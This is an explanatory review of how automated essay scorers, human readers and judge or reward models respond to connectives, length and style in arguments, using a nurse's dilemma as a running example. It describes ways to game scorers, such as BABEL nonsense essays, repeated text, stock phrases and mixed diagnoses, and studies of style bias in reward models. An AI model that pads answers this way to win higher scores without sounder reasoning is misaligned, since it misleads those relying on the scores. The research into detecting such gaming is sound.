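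In a sample of 200 people, the older set of checks excluded 46 and the newer set excluded 8. These totals also include people excluded for answering at random, leaving answers out or failing to distinguish between items. In the researchers' experience, inconsistent ratings and rankings accounted for most exclusions under the older checks, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people chose items for their sound.

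A researcher could use the same idea to help test a judge model, by adding a meaningless sentence such as "The sanctity of the dose transcends the reciprocity of silence" to the unsound answer and checking whether the answer's score rises. The sentence would have to be new, because the published items may be in the model's training data. A judge that ignored it might still reward "Respect for human dignity requires candour", which is meaningful but doesn't address the patient's risk of bleeding.

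## What automated essay scoring found about connectives and quality

Automated essay scoring uses a program to predict the mark a human grader would give an essay. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, so it offers the longest record of countable features being used as proxies for good argument. The essays mostly argue about general topics, such as whether television has replaced religion, and graders mark them for writing as well as reasoning.

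### How a feature-based scorer works

Ellis Page, who built the first scorer, distinguished a quality graders care about, such as apt word choice, which he called a "trin", from a feature a computer can count in its place, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones, which he called a "prox". Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that scoring programs had not really progressed beyond this idea in the next fifty years.

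To build a scorer, developers count features in essays that people have already marked. They then choose a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the human marks, typically by minimising the squared differences. To score a new essay, the program counts the same features and applies the same weights. An invented scorer with three features might use this formula:

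score = 0.4 + 0.5L + 0.2C + 0.3W

L is the length in hundreds of words, C is connectives per 100 words, and W is the average number of letters per word. Suppose two students write about the nurse who promised to keep quiet about the double dose.

| | Sound essay | Unsound essay |
|---|---|---|
| Length in hundreds of words (L) | 4 | 4 |
| Connectives per 100 words (C) | 1 | 4 |
| Average letters per word (W) | 4 | 5 |
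| Predicted score | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The unsound essay scores 0.9 points higher, 0.6 from connectives and 0.3 from longer words. No feature measures whether the student mentioned the patient.

The weights are fitted to graders' marks. If graders gave higher marks to essays with more connectives, other things being equal, a weight of 0.2 helps predict their marks for similar essays by similar students. If they had given such essays lower marks, the weight would be negative, and a student could raise the predicted mark by deleting connectives such as "because".

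Page's essay scoring system used word count, sentence length and punctuation, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The best-known later system is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, has used since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version as having a small set of features and a single scoring model for all the questions in a test. According to Perelman, e-rater judged vocabulary by the rarity and length of words, and development by the number and length of an essay's parts.

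All these systems imitate human marks without information about the reasons for them. ETS has acknowledged that how raters think is not well known. A feature may therefore get a high weight because graders valued it or because it happened to accompany something they valued.

### Connectives in essays by native speakers

Textbooks often tell students that connectives improve an essay. McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010), in *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, tested this on 120 argumentative essays by first-year students at Mississippi State University. Five writing tutors scored the essays on the 1-to-6 scale used for the SAT, an American college admission test. A program called Coh-Metrix then measured the essays' cohesion, the explicit cues that link parts of a text, such as connectives and repeated words.

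None of the 13 connective measures differed significantly between the higher-marked and lower-marked essays, and none correlated significantly with the marks. The same was true of 13 measures of repeated words and ideas. Graders gave higher marks to essays with more words before the main verb (r = 0.34), more varied vocabulary (r = 0.20) and rarer words (r = 0.35). These features usually make a text harder to read.

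With 120 essays, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak one. The positive findings were also weaker in a larger sample, where the three language features together accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in marks, down from 22 per cent, according to *Natural language processing in an intelligent writing strategy tutoring system*.

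Crossley and McNamara (2010), in *Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency*, looked more closely at what graders respond to. Two experienced writing teachers rated 184 essays from the same university, 100 of them from the earlier study. They gave each essay an overall mark and separate ratings for 14 features, including coherence, or how well the essay holds together for its reader.

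In the 123 essays used to fit the statistical model, coherence correlated with the overall mark at 0.80, more strongly than any other feature. This figure is probably too high, because the same two teachers rated both, and an essay that made a good general impression probably did well on both. The two teachers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.37 for coherence and 0.53 for the overall mark.

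Crossley and McNamara then compared the coherence ratings with counts from Coh-Metrix.

| Measure | Correlation with rated coherence |
|---|---|
| Pronouns and similar words that refer back to an earlier sentence | −0.35 |
| Causal verbs and particles | −0.26 |
| Connectives of time | −0.24 |
| Causal subordinators, such as "because" | −0.21 |
| Content words repeated between sentences | −0.19 |
| Subordinating conjunctions, such as "until", "though" and "since" | +0.24 |

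Teachers tended to rate essays with more causal subordinators as slightly less coherent, but a correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in their coherence ratings. Crossley and McNamara also tested many measures, so a few would probably reach significance by chance.

The positive result for subordinating conjunctions shows that the correlation with essay quality depends heavily on which words are counted. Crossley and McNamara suspect that this measure detects complex sentences, which graders tend to like, rather than cohesion. "Since" can also mean "because", so the two lists overlap in function even though their correlations have opposite signs.

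### Links across a whole essay

Most connectives join neighbouring clauses or sentences. An essay can also connect ideas across paragraphs, as when a student describes the danger of bleeding in the second paragraph and returns to it in the fourth when weighing the promise.

In 313 timed essays, again by first-year students in Mississippi, those that repeated words from one paragraph to the next got higher ratings for both organisation and overall quality, but most measures of connectives had no significant relation to the organisation ratings. In essays held back for testing, a model based only on cohesion accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in overall quality, and its two strongest positive features were both links between paragraphs.

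Links between paragraphs may be more informative because a student who keeps returning to the same considerations is probably developing a single argument. But the program counted repeated words, and a student could mention "the patient" in every paragraph without explaining why the patient's risk outweighs the promise.

### Why the sign can change

Crossley and McNamara attribute their negative correlations to readers' knowledge. Earlier reading experiments found that people who know little about a subject understand a text better when it states the links between ideas. People who know a lot can supply the links themselves, and sometimes understand more when they have to. A doctor who reads "He has had twice the dose. He needs watching" doesn't need a "because", but a visitor to the ward might. Teachers of writing know plenty about television and equality, so they may find connectives unnecessary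 in essays on these topics. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't include less knowledgeable graders for comparison.

The link between connectives and quality also depends on who is writing. Using "therefore" correctly may be a sign of progress in people who are still learning a language, but it doesn't distinguish fluent writers from one another, and their heavy use of it may come from following a formula.

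The evidence on second-language learners is mixed. Crossley and McNamara's *Predicting second language writing proficiency* (2010) found that essays by secondary pupils in Hong Kong tended to get lower marks when they had more connectives such as "and" and "therefore". The five features that best predicted the marks mostly concerned vocabulary. McNamara and colleagues cite a study of 50 students at a Chinese university, which found that better writing tended to have more repeated words and similar links, and a study of eight postgraduates in Thailand, which found no relation between cohesion and tutors' comments.

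Links between sentences can also go with higher or lower marks depending on the task. Essays with more of them got lower marks when learners wrote from their own opinions. But some of these links went with higher marks when learners had to combine material from texts they had read or heard, perhaps because the task required them to fit the sources together.

A correlation across writers also doesn't show how adding links would affect a particular essay's ratings. In *Say more and be more coherent* (2016), Crossley and McNamara had experts rate essays before and after revision. Improving an essay's cohesion raised its ratings for both coherence and overall quality, while adding content raised only the rating for overall quality. Cohesion includes more than connectives, so the gains from improving it can't be attributed to connectives alone.

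This experiment is compatible with the negative correlations. Suppose one more "because" per 100 words always raises an essay's mark by 0.2 points, but weak writers use three per 100 words and average 3 points, while strong writers use one and average 5. Across all the essays, "because" then correlates with lower marks, even though adding one always helps. Someone editing an essay to raise its score cares about the effect of adding the word, and the correlation can have the opposite sign.

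### Early attempts to fool e-rater

Powers, Burstein and colleagues at ETS invited experts to write essays that e-rater would score wrongly (*Stumping E-Rater*, 2001). The experts could raise the score by repeating sentences or whole paragraphs, or by using stock phrases such as "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis", which suggest that the writer is comparing positions or reaching a conclusion. Powers and colleagues warned against using e-rater as the only scorer in an important test, and ETS later added flags for suspicious essays.

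Students had already tried something similar on human graders. Perelman quotes a 1983 account of a placement test at Brooklyn College, where readers noticed that a batch of papers used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph, and recognised the pattern as test preparation. Perelman believes that a scoring program would have rewarded it. That is likely for some programs, but nobody ran those papers through one.

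Candidates may also have gamed e-rater in real examinations. On one essay in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for graduate schools, e-rater scored candidates from mainland China about 0.6 standard deviations higher than human graders did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching candidates to memorise long passages, which human graders would recognise as partly off topic. Perelman points to another possible explanation, that e-rater missed many errors in the use of "a" and "the".

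### BABEL and the reply from ETS

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator in four weekly meetings. It takes one to three words and produces a nonsense essay. One essay begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." The sentences are grammatical enough to look like an argument, but they use "although", "additionally" and "despite the fact that" without connecting any ideas.

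Perelman submitted BABEL essays to a practice website for the GRE, where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Of the 38 essays that received scores, 16 got a 6 and none got less than 4. Fourteen of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words. On his website, *BABEL Generator*, Perelman reports that another essay got a zero for being off topic, with a warning about its length.

The experiment showed that e-rater could give full marks to an essay without a meaningful argument. It didn't show how much the connectives contributed, because BABEL essays were also long and full of rare words. The essays wouldn't have earned those marks in the real test, where a human grader also scored each essay and a second one scored it if the first disagreed with e-rater.

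ETS responded by building a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes improving a scorer as a repeated process of finding new strategies and developing ways to deal with them. In December 2023, ETS obtained a patent covering a classifier trained on computer-generated nonsense and good-faith essays.

Perelman objects that no candidate could run BABEL in an examination room, so the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist. He thinks the real risk is that students learn to pad ordinary essays with long words. He adds that an updated e-rater still gave a 5 to about three quarters of the 20,000 BABEL essays in one of the ETS study's data sets.

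The detector was a reasonable safeguard against nonsense, because a high score does little harm if a flag sends the essay to a human grader. But Perelman is right that it did little to fix the scoring problem. A classifier that recognises BABEL's nonsense can't be expected to flag the unsound answer to the nurse, because that answer is intelligible.

BABEL is now outdated. *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) notes that even untrained readers could easily recognise the machine-generated essays of a few years earlier. Current models write fluent essays that make sense. In *AI-generated Essays*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) report that such essays expose limitations in e-rater, and call for new features that capture deeper thinking.

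### Scorers built on language models

Newer scorers can use a language model to look for content that older programs couldn't detect. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested one that marks short answers about difficult situations, such as a quarrel between two friends who are leading a project. The exam is closer to moral advice than most essay tests, and one of the four areas it covers is social and ethical responsibility.

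The scorer still fits its weights to human scores, but its features come from a language model that labels whether an answer shows, for example, a good way to resolve a conflict. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and scored them again on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Change to the answer | Average score | Effect in standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Repeating the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
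| Adding a sentence that names the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restating the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Adding a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |

An earlier study of a different scorer found that repeating the answer raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The newer scorer evidently does not have this weakness.

The stock sentence was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." It has some relevant content, but candidates can memorise it and add it to almost any answer. The average gain was small, but the standard deviation of scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones.

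Walsh and Ivan also had a model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex language. They conclude that differences of up to about six school grades in reading level had little effect on scores. Across the full range they tested, though, the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex, a bigger change than the stock sentence produced. The simplest versions were also the shortest and may have lost some content, so style might not explain the whole difference.

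Irrelevant answers lost far more points than repetitive ones, but many still earned some credit. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with the wrong question, the average score fell to 1.69 if the question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 if it tested the same one. Answers paired with a same-skill question kept about two thirds of their points above the minimum. They evidently earned credit for a general willingness to listen and compromise, even though they addressed another situation. Similarly, a model could give the nurse general advice about honesty and care without addressing the blood thinner.

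Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one scorer. They didn't add or remove connectives, so their results support only an indirect conclusion, that a scorer looking for specific content can be fairly resistant to padding.

### Gamed answers in medicine

Wrong answers are easier to identify in medical examinations. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied a program that compares each new answer with answers already marked by people and copies the mark of the closest match. The program was highly accurate on real answers, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1.

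They then simulated three strategies for a student who doesn't know the diagnosis: copying words from the question, summarising the case, and listing the correct diagnosis along with plausible wrong ones. Such a list is incorrect under the marking rules. The table gives false positive rates, the share of these answers that the program accepted. Adversarial training adds gamed answers, labelled as wrong, to the program's training examples.

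| Strategy | Before adversarial training | After training on all three strategies | After training on the other two only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying words from the question | 0.061 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Summarising the case | 0.189 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Mixing correct and wrong diagnoses | 0.435 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The program accepted more than four in ten of the mixed answers, a serious weakness hidden by its high accuracy on honest answers. Training it on all three strategies removed most of the errors. Training it on only two also reduced errors on the third when the third was summaries or mixed answers, but not when it was copied words.

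Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to mark 100 gamed answers of each kind. It accepted 11 per cent of those with copied words, 3 per cent of the summaries and 1 per cent of the mixed answers, so its weaknesses were nearly the reverse of the other program's. When GPT-4 made a mistake, its explanation sometimes cited symptoms or keywords that fitted the expected diagnosis, even though the student hadn't given that diagnosis.

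The mixed answers from essay scoring have a parallel in moral text. A model could list the promise, the patient's risk, the colleague's career and hospital policy without weighing them, and still meet *MoReBench* criteria that require only a mention.

### How closely models agree with human graders

Developers usually judge an automated essay scorer by how closely its scores match those of human raters. The common measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does but weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Researchers at ETS have treated 0.70 as the preferred minimum.

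Li, Chen and colleagues collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 that compared language models with human graders. For 38 of these studies, they recorded a measure of agreement between the models and the human graders. Its values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70. In one study, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the essays. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and examples, but the studies differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

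Most of these studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are older models, so current models may agree with people more closely. Part of that agreement could come from a shared preference for words such as "therefore". Most of the tasks were language-learning exercises, and only seven studies used essays that tested knowledge of a subject.

### What carries over to moral answers

Examiners have good reason to reward language skill, because they want to know how well a student writes. The criteria in the SAT guide McNamara and colleagues used include critical thinking and appropriate evidence, but also apt vocabulary, varied sentences and few errors. A student who uses "although" correctly in a second language has shown a skill the examiner wants to measure.

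In student essays, connectives can go with better arguments because stronger students tend to be better at both writing and reasoning. This source of correlation is mostly absent when one current language model writes all the answers, because it writes equally fluently when its argument is unsound. Connectives might still correlate with quality for another reason, for example if the model tends to write "however" when it has found a real objection, but we can't tell from marks for student essays whether this happens.

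A fitted weight reflects what particular graders rewarded in particular writers' work, and even among students its sign could change with the task or the word list. So a developer who fits a scorer to ratings of one model's moral answers can't assume that the same weights will suit the next model, or a reader who knows more about medicine than the raters did.

Walsh and Ivan edited answers and scored them again to measure how changes in wording affected the score. This method also suits moral text. The medical study by Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues is harder to adapt to moral text because it used an answer key to count false positives.

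## How human readers respond to the wording of moral arguments

Essay scorers and reward models learn from people's judgments, so they can inherit any preference readers have for moral arguments that sound educated. Most experiments on moral text compare arguments by different writers, which differ in both wording and reasons, so it is hard to tell which readers preferred. Some experiments change little besides the wording, but the best known of these used requests for favours and persuasive texts, not moral justifications.

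### Students' answers and GPT-4's

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 286 US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Half the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and half merely broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A philosophy student wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers chose the best student passages from a class of 68 but took GPT-4's first attempt each time. They didn't tell participants at this stage that a model was involved, and only seven guessed it.

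For each of ten qualities, participants picked one passage or stated no preference. In the table, a lead of 2 means GPT-4 won two more of the ten pairs than the students did.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agrees with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Written by a better person | 1.08 |
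| More compassionate | −0.01 |

The results for compassion and for how emotional or biased a passage seemed were not significant. Overall, the median participant favoured GPT-4 by 1.4 pairs in ten. Aharoni and colleagues describe the effect as large (r = 0.64), but this statistic mostly reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, not how far they leaned.

GPT-4 did best on intelligence and rationality, the qualities that readers can most easily infer from vocabulary. Style could explain this result, but so could better reasons, which would also make a passage seem more intelligent and rational. The qualities may not be independent, since participants who favoured GPT-4 on one tended to favour it on others. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar association when they asked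 758 people to imagine seeking advice from a language model. Those who thought the models more intelligent and likeable also thought them more morally capable.

GPT-4's answers were originally much longer than the students', an obvious confounder, so Aharoni and colleagues told it to use at most 600 characters. Its passages then averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, a difference of about a dozen words, which the researchers partly disguised with line spacing. Such differences are common. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, the models' messages averaged 237 words and people's 200, and the models also used a higher proportion of long words.

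The researchers also removed phrases such as "In my opinion" from both sets, because almost all of GPT-4's answers began with one. This made the comparison fairer, but it means the ratings don't show how readers would have responded to GPT-4's usual, more tentative wording.

One pair of justifications shows how hard it is to separate style from content. In the scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote, "The act is wrong because he hurt an innocent man", and added that the robber's intentions were bad from the start. GPT-4 called the threat "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy", then used "Additionally" to introduce a point about addiction.

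GPT-4 uses more elevated vocabulary, but only the student uses "because". The student's first reason is doubtful, since the scenario doesn't mention an injury, while GPT-4 correctly identifies the wrong as a threat to someone's life. A reader could prefer GPT-4's passage for its vocabulary or its accuracy, and the rating would be the same either way.

### What participants noticed

After participants rated the passages, Aharoni and colleagues told them that a computer had written one in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80 per cent were right more than half the time. Participants then selected the ways in which the two kinds of passage seemed to differ.

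| Difference | Participants who selected it |
|---|---|
| Word choice | 70% |
| Length | 70% |
| How emotional the explanation was | 58% |
| How rational the explanation was | 48% |
| Variety of reasons | 40% |
| Clarity | 40% |
| Grammar | 37% |

Participants selected features of the wording more often than features of the reasoning, and most noticed the length difference even after the researchers had reduced it. But these answers describe how the passages differed, not why participants had rated one more highly. Someone who notices elevated vocabulary might be impressed by it or discount it. Participants also answered after learning that a computer was involved, which may have led them to look for differences they had ignored before.

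### The dispute over style

In November 2025, Warren, Nichols and colleagues published a critical reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, in the same journal as the study. They attribute GPT-4's advantage to how its passages were written. As Liew and colleagues summarise the argument, specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features (measurable properties of language that affect how people process it, such as how common a word is) can predispose people to see artificial agents as morally superior.

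The original ten pairs alone can't show that style drives the ratings. Even if the passages with rarer words always got higher ratings, those passages would also be GPT-4's, so its reasons could explain the ratings instead. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes the style but keeps the reasons the same, for instance by rewriting the student's reasons about the robbery in GPT-4's vocabulary.

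Aharoni and his co-author Eddy Nahmias published a response alongside the reply. Liew and colleagues cite both this response and the original study for the view that sophisticated linguistic and structural cues may shape how intelligent a model seems. Aharoni and his colleagues had already accepted in the original study that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a passage means. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mainly about how much of GPT-4's advantage style explains.

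If style fully explains readers' preference for GPT-4's answers, then they didn't prefer its reasons to the students', but those reasons could still be good. In the nurse's case, readers might choose between two sound answers and prefer the one with "because" and "however" for its style alone.

If readers choose a poorly reasoned answer, that does not show that its style misled them. Some might choose it because they share its assumption that honest nurses report errors, and they would still choose it if it were worded plainly.

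To show that GPT-4 reasoned badly, someone would have to assess its arguments without relying on lay impressions, for example by checking whether each premise is acceptable and relevant. Aharoni and colleagues used trained raters to select the best of the students' passages, but the raters did not assess GPT-4's.

For anyone who uses such ratings to train or test a model, the size of the style effect matters more than whether it exists. If good wording raises every answer's rating a little, the sound answer to the nurse will usually still score higher than the unsound one. The ratings become misleading when good wording can raise the unsound answer's score above that of a plainly worded sound one. The study can't show whether this happens because it didn't include deliberately unsound passages.

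### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist* and is a more demanding comparison than first-year philosophy students. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

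According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's New York Times column, The Ethicist. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. A text analysis found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could partly explain its higher ratings but wasn't the only factor.

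The finding about moral language may mean that readers are impressed by words such as "integrity", or that they want advice that is explicit about the values at stake, as GPT-4o's may have been more often. Positive language is easier to separate from the quality of the reasons. Telling the nurse that her concern is admirable may make her like the advice more, but it doesn't help her decide whether to speak to the doctor.

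Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He considers it wrong to treat the average evaluator's judgment as more reliable than Appiah's, because a paid evaluator who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about at length. This is a good objection to calling the model a better ethicist, but it doesn't undermine the finding about what readers prefer, and reward models are trained on those preferences.

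Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed both style and expertise in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write more like him, then had it answer 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. The readers were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. They didn't know whether Appiah or GPT-4 had written each piece of advice.

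Some readers rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that was not significant. Other readers saw both pieces of advice and chose GPT-4's as the more useful one 57 per cent of the time.

| Readers | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Recruited online | 59.6% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

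Only the online group's result was significant on its own. Just 11 of the experts made these direct comparisons, so a larger group of experts could easily have had the opposite preference.

The model therefore did about as well as the columnist even when it was imitating the columnist's style, so differences in style are less likely to explain all the results of this kind. But one sample reply may not have removed every difference, and the experiment didn't include advice in GPT-4's ordinary style, so it can't show how much the imitation affected the results. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

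### When readers suspect a machine

In the studies discussed so far, readers rated the texts without knowing that a model had written some of them. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, told participants this from the start and paid them five cents for each text whose source they identified correctly. The texts were answers to 60 scenarios, including moral dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Half came from people and half from two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both very old by 2026 standards.

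The 230 participants each judged about 46 answers. They guessed the source of each answer and indicated whether they agreed with its verdict and with its justification. The researchers averaged the two agreement responses into one score. Participants identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time for the older model's set of texts and 71 per cent for the newer model's.

Participants were more likely to guess that a person had written a text if it was short, contained typing errors or used the first person. The study's abstract states that these countable features also influenced agreement, but in the results none of the three predicted agreement for the original texts. The only significant effect on agreement came from first-person wording in a set of texts that the researchers had altered.

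Garcia and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict participants' responses from the words in each text, then estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions. "Additionally" and "reason" predicted both that a model had written a text and that participants would think so. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement.

Readers may have disagreed with answers containing words like "save" because of the acts the answers recommended, not the words themselves. Such words often appeared in answers to the most disturbing dilemmas, where both people and models were least willing to endorse the proposed act. A participant who thinks that nobody should push a man off a bridge will disagree with an answer that recommends it to save lives, however it is worded. The analysis also provides little evidence about "because", since the researchers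 first removed common English words and the standard lists of such words include it.

Participants agreed less with texts they attributed to a model, whether or not the attribution was correct. Formal connectives could therefore make some readers less likely to agree. A reader who assumes that a person wrote an answer might take "additionally" as a sign of education, but one who suspects a model might doubt the answer because of it. However, Garcia and colleagues measured participants' beliefs about authorship without controlling them, so participants could also have attributed answers to a model because they disliked them.

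Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by randomly choosing which participants would be told the source of the advice. Readers preferred Appiah's advice to GPT-4's 53.2 per cent of the time with labels and 46.3 per cent of the time without them. Their opinions of the same advice thus depended partly on who they thought had written it, and without a label, wording is one of the few clues to authorship.

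### Rewriting a model's moral arguments

Garcia and colleagues also had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite text-davinci-002's moral arguments to resemble those written by people. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, stay under 120 characters and make occasional spelling mistakes. A new group of participants then judged the rewritten arguments alongside the human ones.

The rewriting made the AI answers harder to identify and seemed to affect agreement in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas. In those dilemmas, participants had agreed with the AI answers more than with people's when reading the original texts, but showed no significant preference with the rewritten ones. Garcia and colleagues suggest that linguistic quality probably influences how acceptable a moral judgment seems.

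The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When the models were considered separately, only text-davinci-003 had a significant advantage in these dilemmas, and the researchers rewrote text-davinci-002's answers. The newer model was also more reluctant to endorse sacrificing someone, so participants may have agreed with its verdicts rather than preferred its prose. Cutting a justification to 120 characters may remove a reason along with the polish. For example, the sound answer to the nurse, if shortened, would probably keep the risk of bleeding but lose the comparison with the promise.

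### An empty "because" at the photocopier

The most famous evidence that people respond to the form of a reason comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters asked people at a university photocopier to let them use it first. Some gave no reason, some gave an empty one ("because I have to make copies") and some gave a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large otherwise.

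| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agreed out of habit when a request came with a reason, without considering what the reason was. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference.

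The first column is weak evidence that "because" is persuasive whatever comes after it, though popular accounts often cite that column alone as proof. The groups were very small. Of the 15 people who heard no reason, 9 agreed, compared with 14 of the 15 who heard an empty reason. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise about one time in twelve. The request with the empty reason was also longer and perhaps more polite, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of one word.

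Valerie Folkes (1985) tested the explanation in a partial replication, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*. She varied whether the person asking could control the reason for the request. People were more willing to help when the reason was outside the person's control, which suggests that they paid attention to the content of the reason even when the favour was small. Langer and her colleagues disputed this interpretation in a published reply.

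Neither experiment used moral arguments, and both measured whether people did a favour, not whether they thought the reason was good. A person can let someone go first while recognising that "I have to make copies" is no reason. The moral equivalent of that reason would be telling the nurse to report the error "because it is the right thing to do". If the result for large favours carries over, the empty reason shouldn't convince her, since much depends on her decision. It might have more effect on a rater who has nothing at stake.

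### Connectives that put readers on guard

Connectives can also make a text less persuasive. *The Forewarning Effect of Coherence Markers in Persuasive Discourse* (Kamalski, Lentz and colleagues, 2008) compared versions of persuasive texts with and without markers of the links between statements. The researchers considered that markers might help by making a text easier to process, or might alert readers that someone was trying to persuade them, which tends to increase resistance.

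Kamalski and colleagues found the warning effect for markers of subjective links, which connect a writer's conclusion to its grounds, but not for markers of objective links, which connect events in the world. This distinction is close to Sweetser's between the ground for a belief and the cause of an event.

A moral verdict always needs a subjective link, because somebody has to conclude what ought to happen. If the finding extends to moral justification, the "therefore" just before the verdict is the connective most likely to make readers wary, while a "because" that explains how the drug works should be harmless. The experiments didn't test this, since they concerned persuasion in general, not judgments of moral reasoning, and a reader who resists a conclusion may still think the argument for it is good.

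Wariness can help the reader. If the "therefore" in the unsound answer makes the nurse suspicious enough to ask why a mistake would cancel a promise, it has helped her find the flaw.

The photocopier result and the warning effect are compatible if readers' response to a connective depends on how closely they read. Someone who barely considers a reason may accept anything in the right form, while someone who examines it may notice the attempt to persuade. Garcia and colleagues' participants spent about a minute reading each answer and making three judgments about it. Raters working at that speed may respond more like the people at the photocopier than like a nurse deciding whether to break a promise.

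## How judge models and reward models respond

The effect of wording is easier to measure in a judge model or reward model than in a human reader. A model can score an answer, then score it again with one marker added, without the first version affecting the second score, whereas a person who has rated one version of a moral argument can't forget it before rating another.

### Changing one marker at a time

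Suppose a researcher takes the plain version of the sound answer to the nurse, adds "because", "however" and "so", and leaves the reasons alone. If s is the score a model gives, the effect of the connectives across n pairs of this kind is

effect = (1/n) × Σ [s(with connectives) − s(without connectives)].

When two texts address the same question and give the same reasons in different words, neither the question nor the reasons can explain a difference in score. Researchers call such texts a counterfactual pair, because one shows what score the other would have received with different wording.

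A positive effect isn't necessarily a bias, since a clearer answer may deserve a slightly higher score. To identify a bias, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the model, such as people's choices between the same two versions or a correct answer that the edit can't change.

It is also hard to change only the marker. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it may drop a detail or fix a clumsy phrase. One remedy is to rewrite the answer twice, first to add the marker and then to remove it. The researcher compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so accidental changes are likely to affect both texts.

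### Lists, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this double rewriting to test five features, with 100 questions for each. The study covered four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, and three judge models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also compared the two versions in each pair, and their majority view counted as the human preference.

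| Feature | What the marked version does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Presents the points as a list | Models chose it in 89.5% of pairs; people liked it about as much as the reward models did |
| Length | Uses more words to say much the same | Models chose it in 60.1% of pairs |
| Jargon | Replaces plain words with technical ones | Reward models conflicted with people in more than half of pairs |
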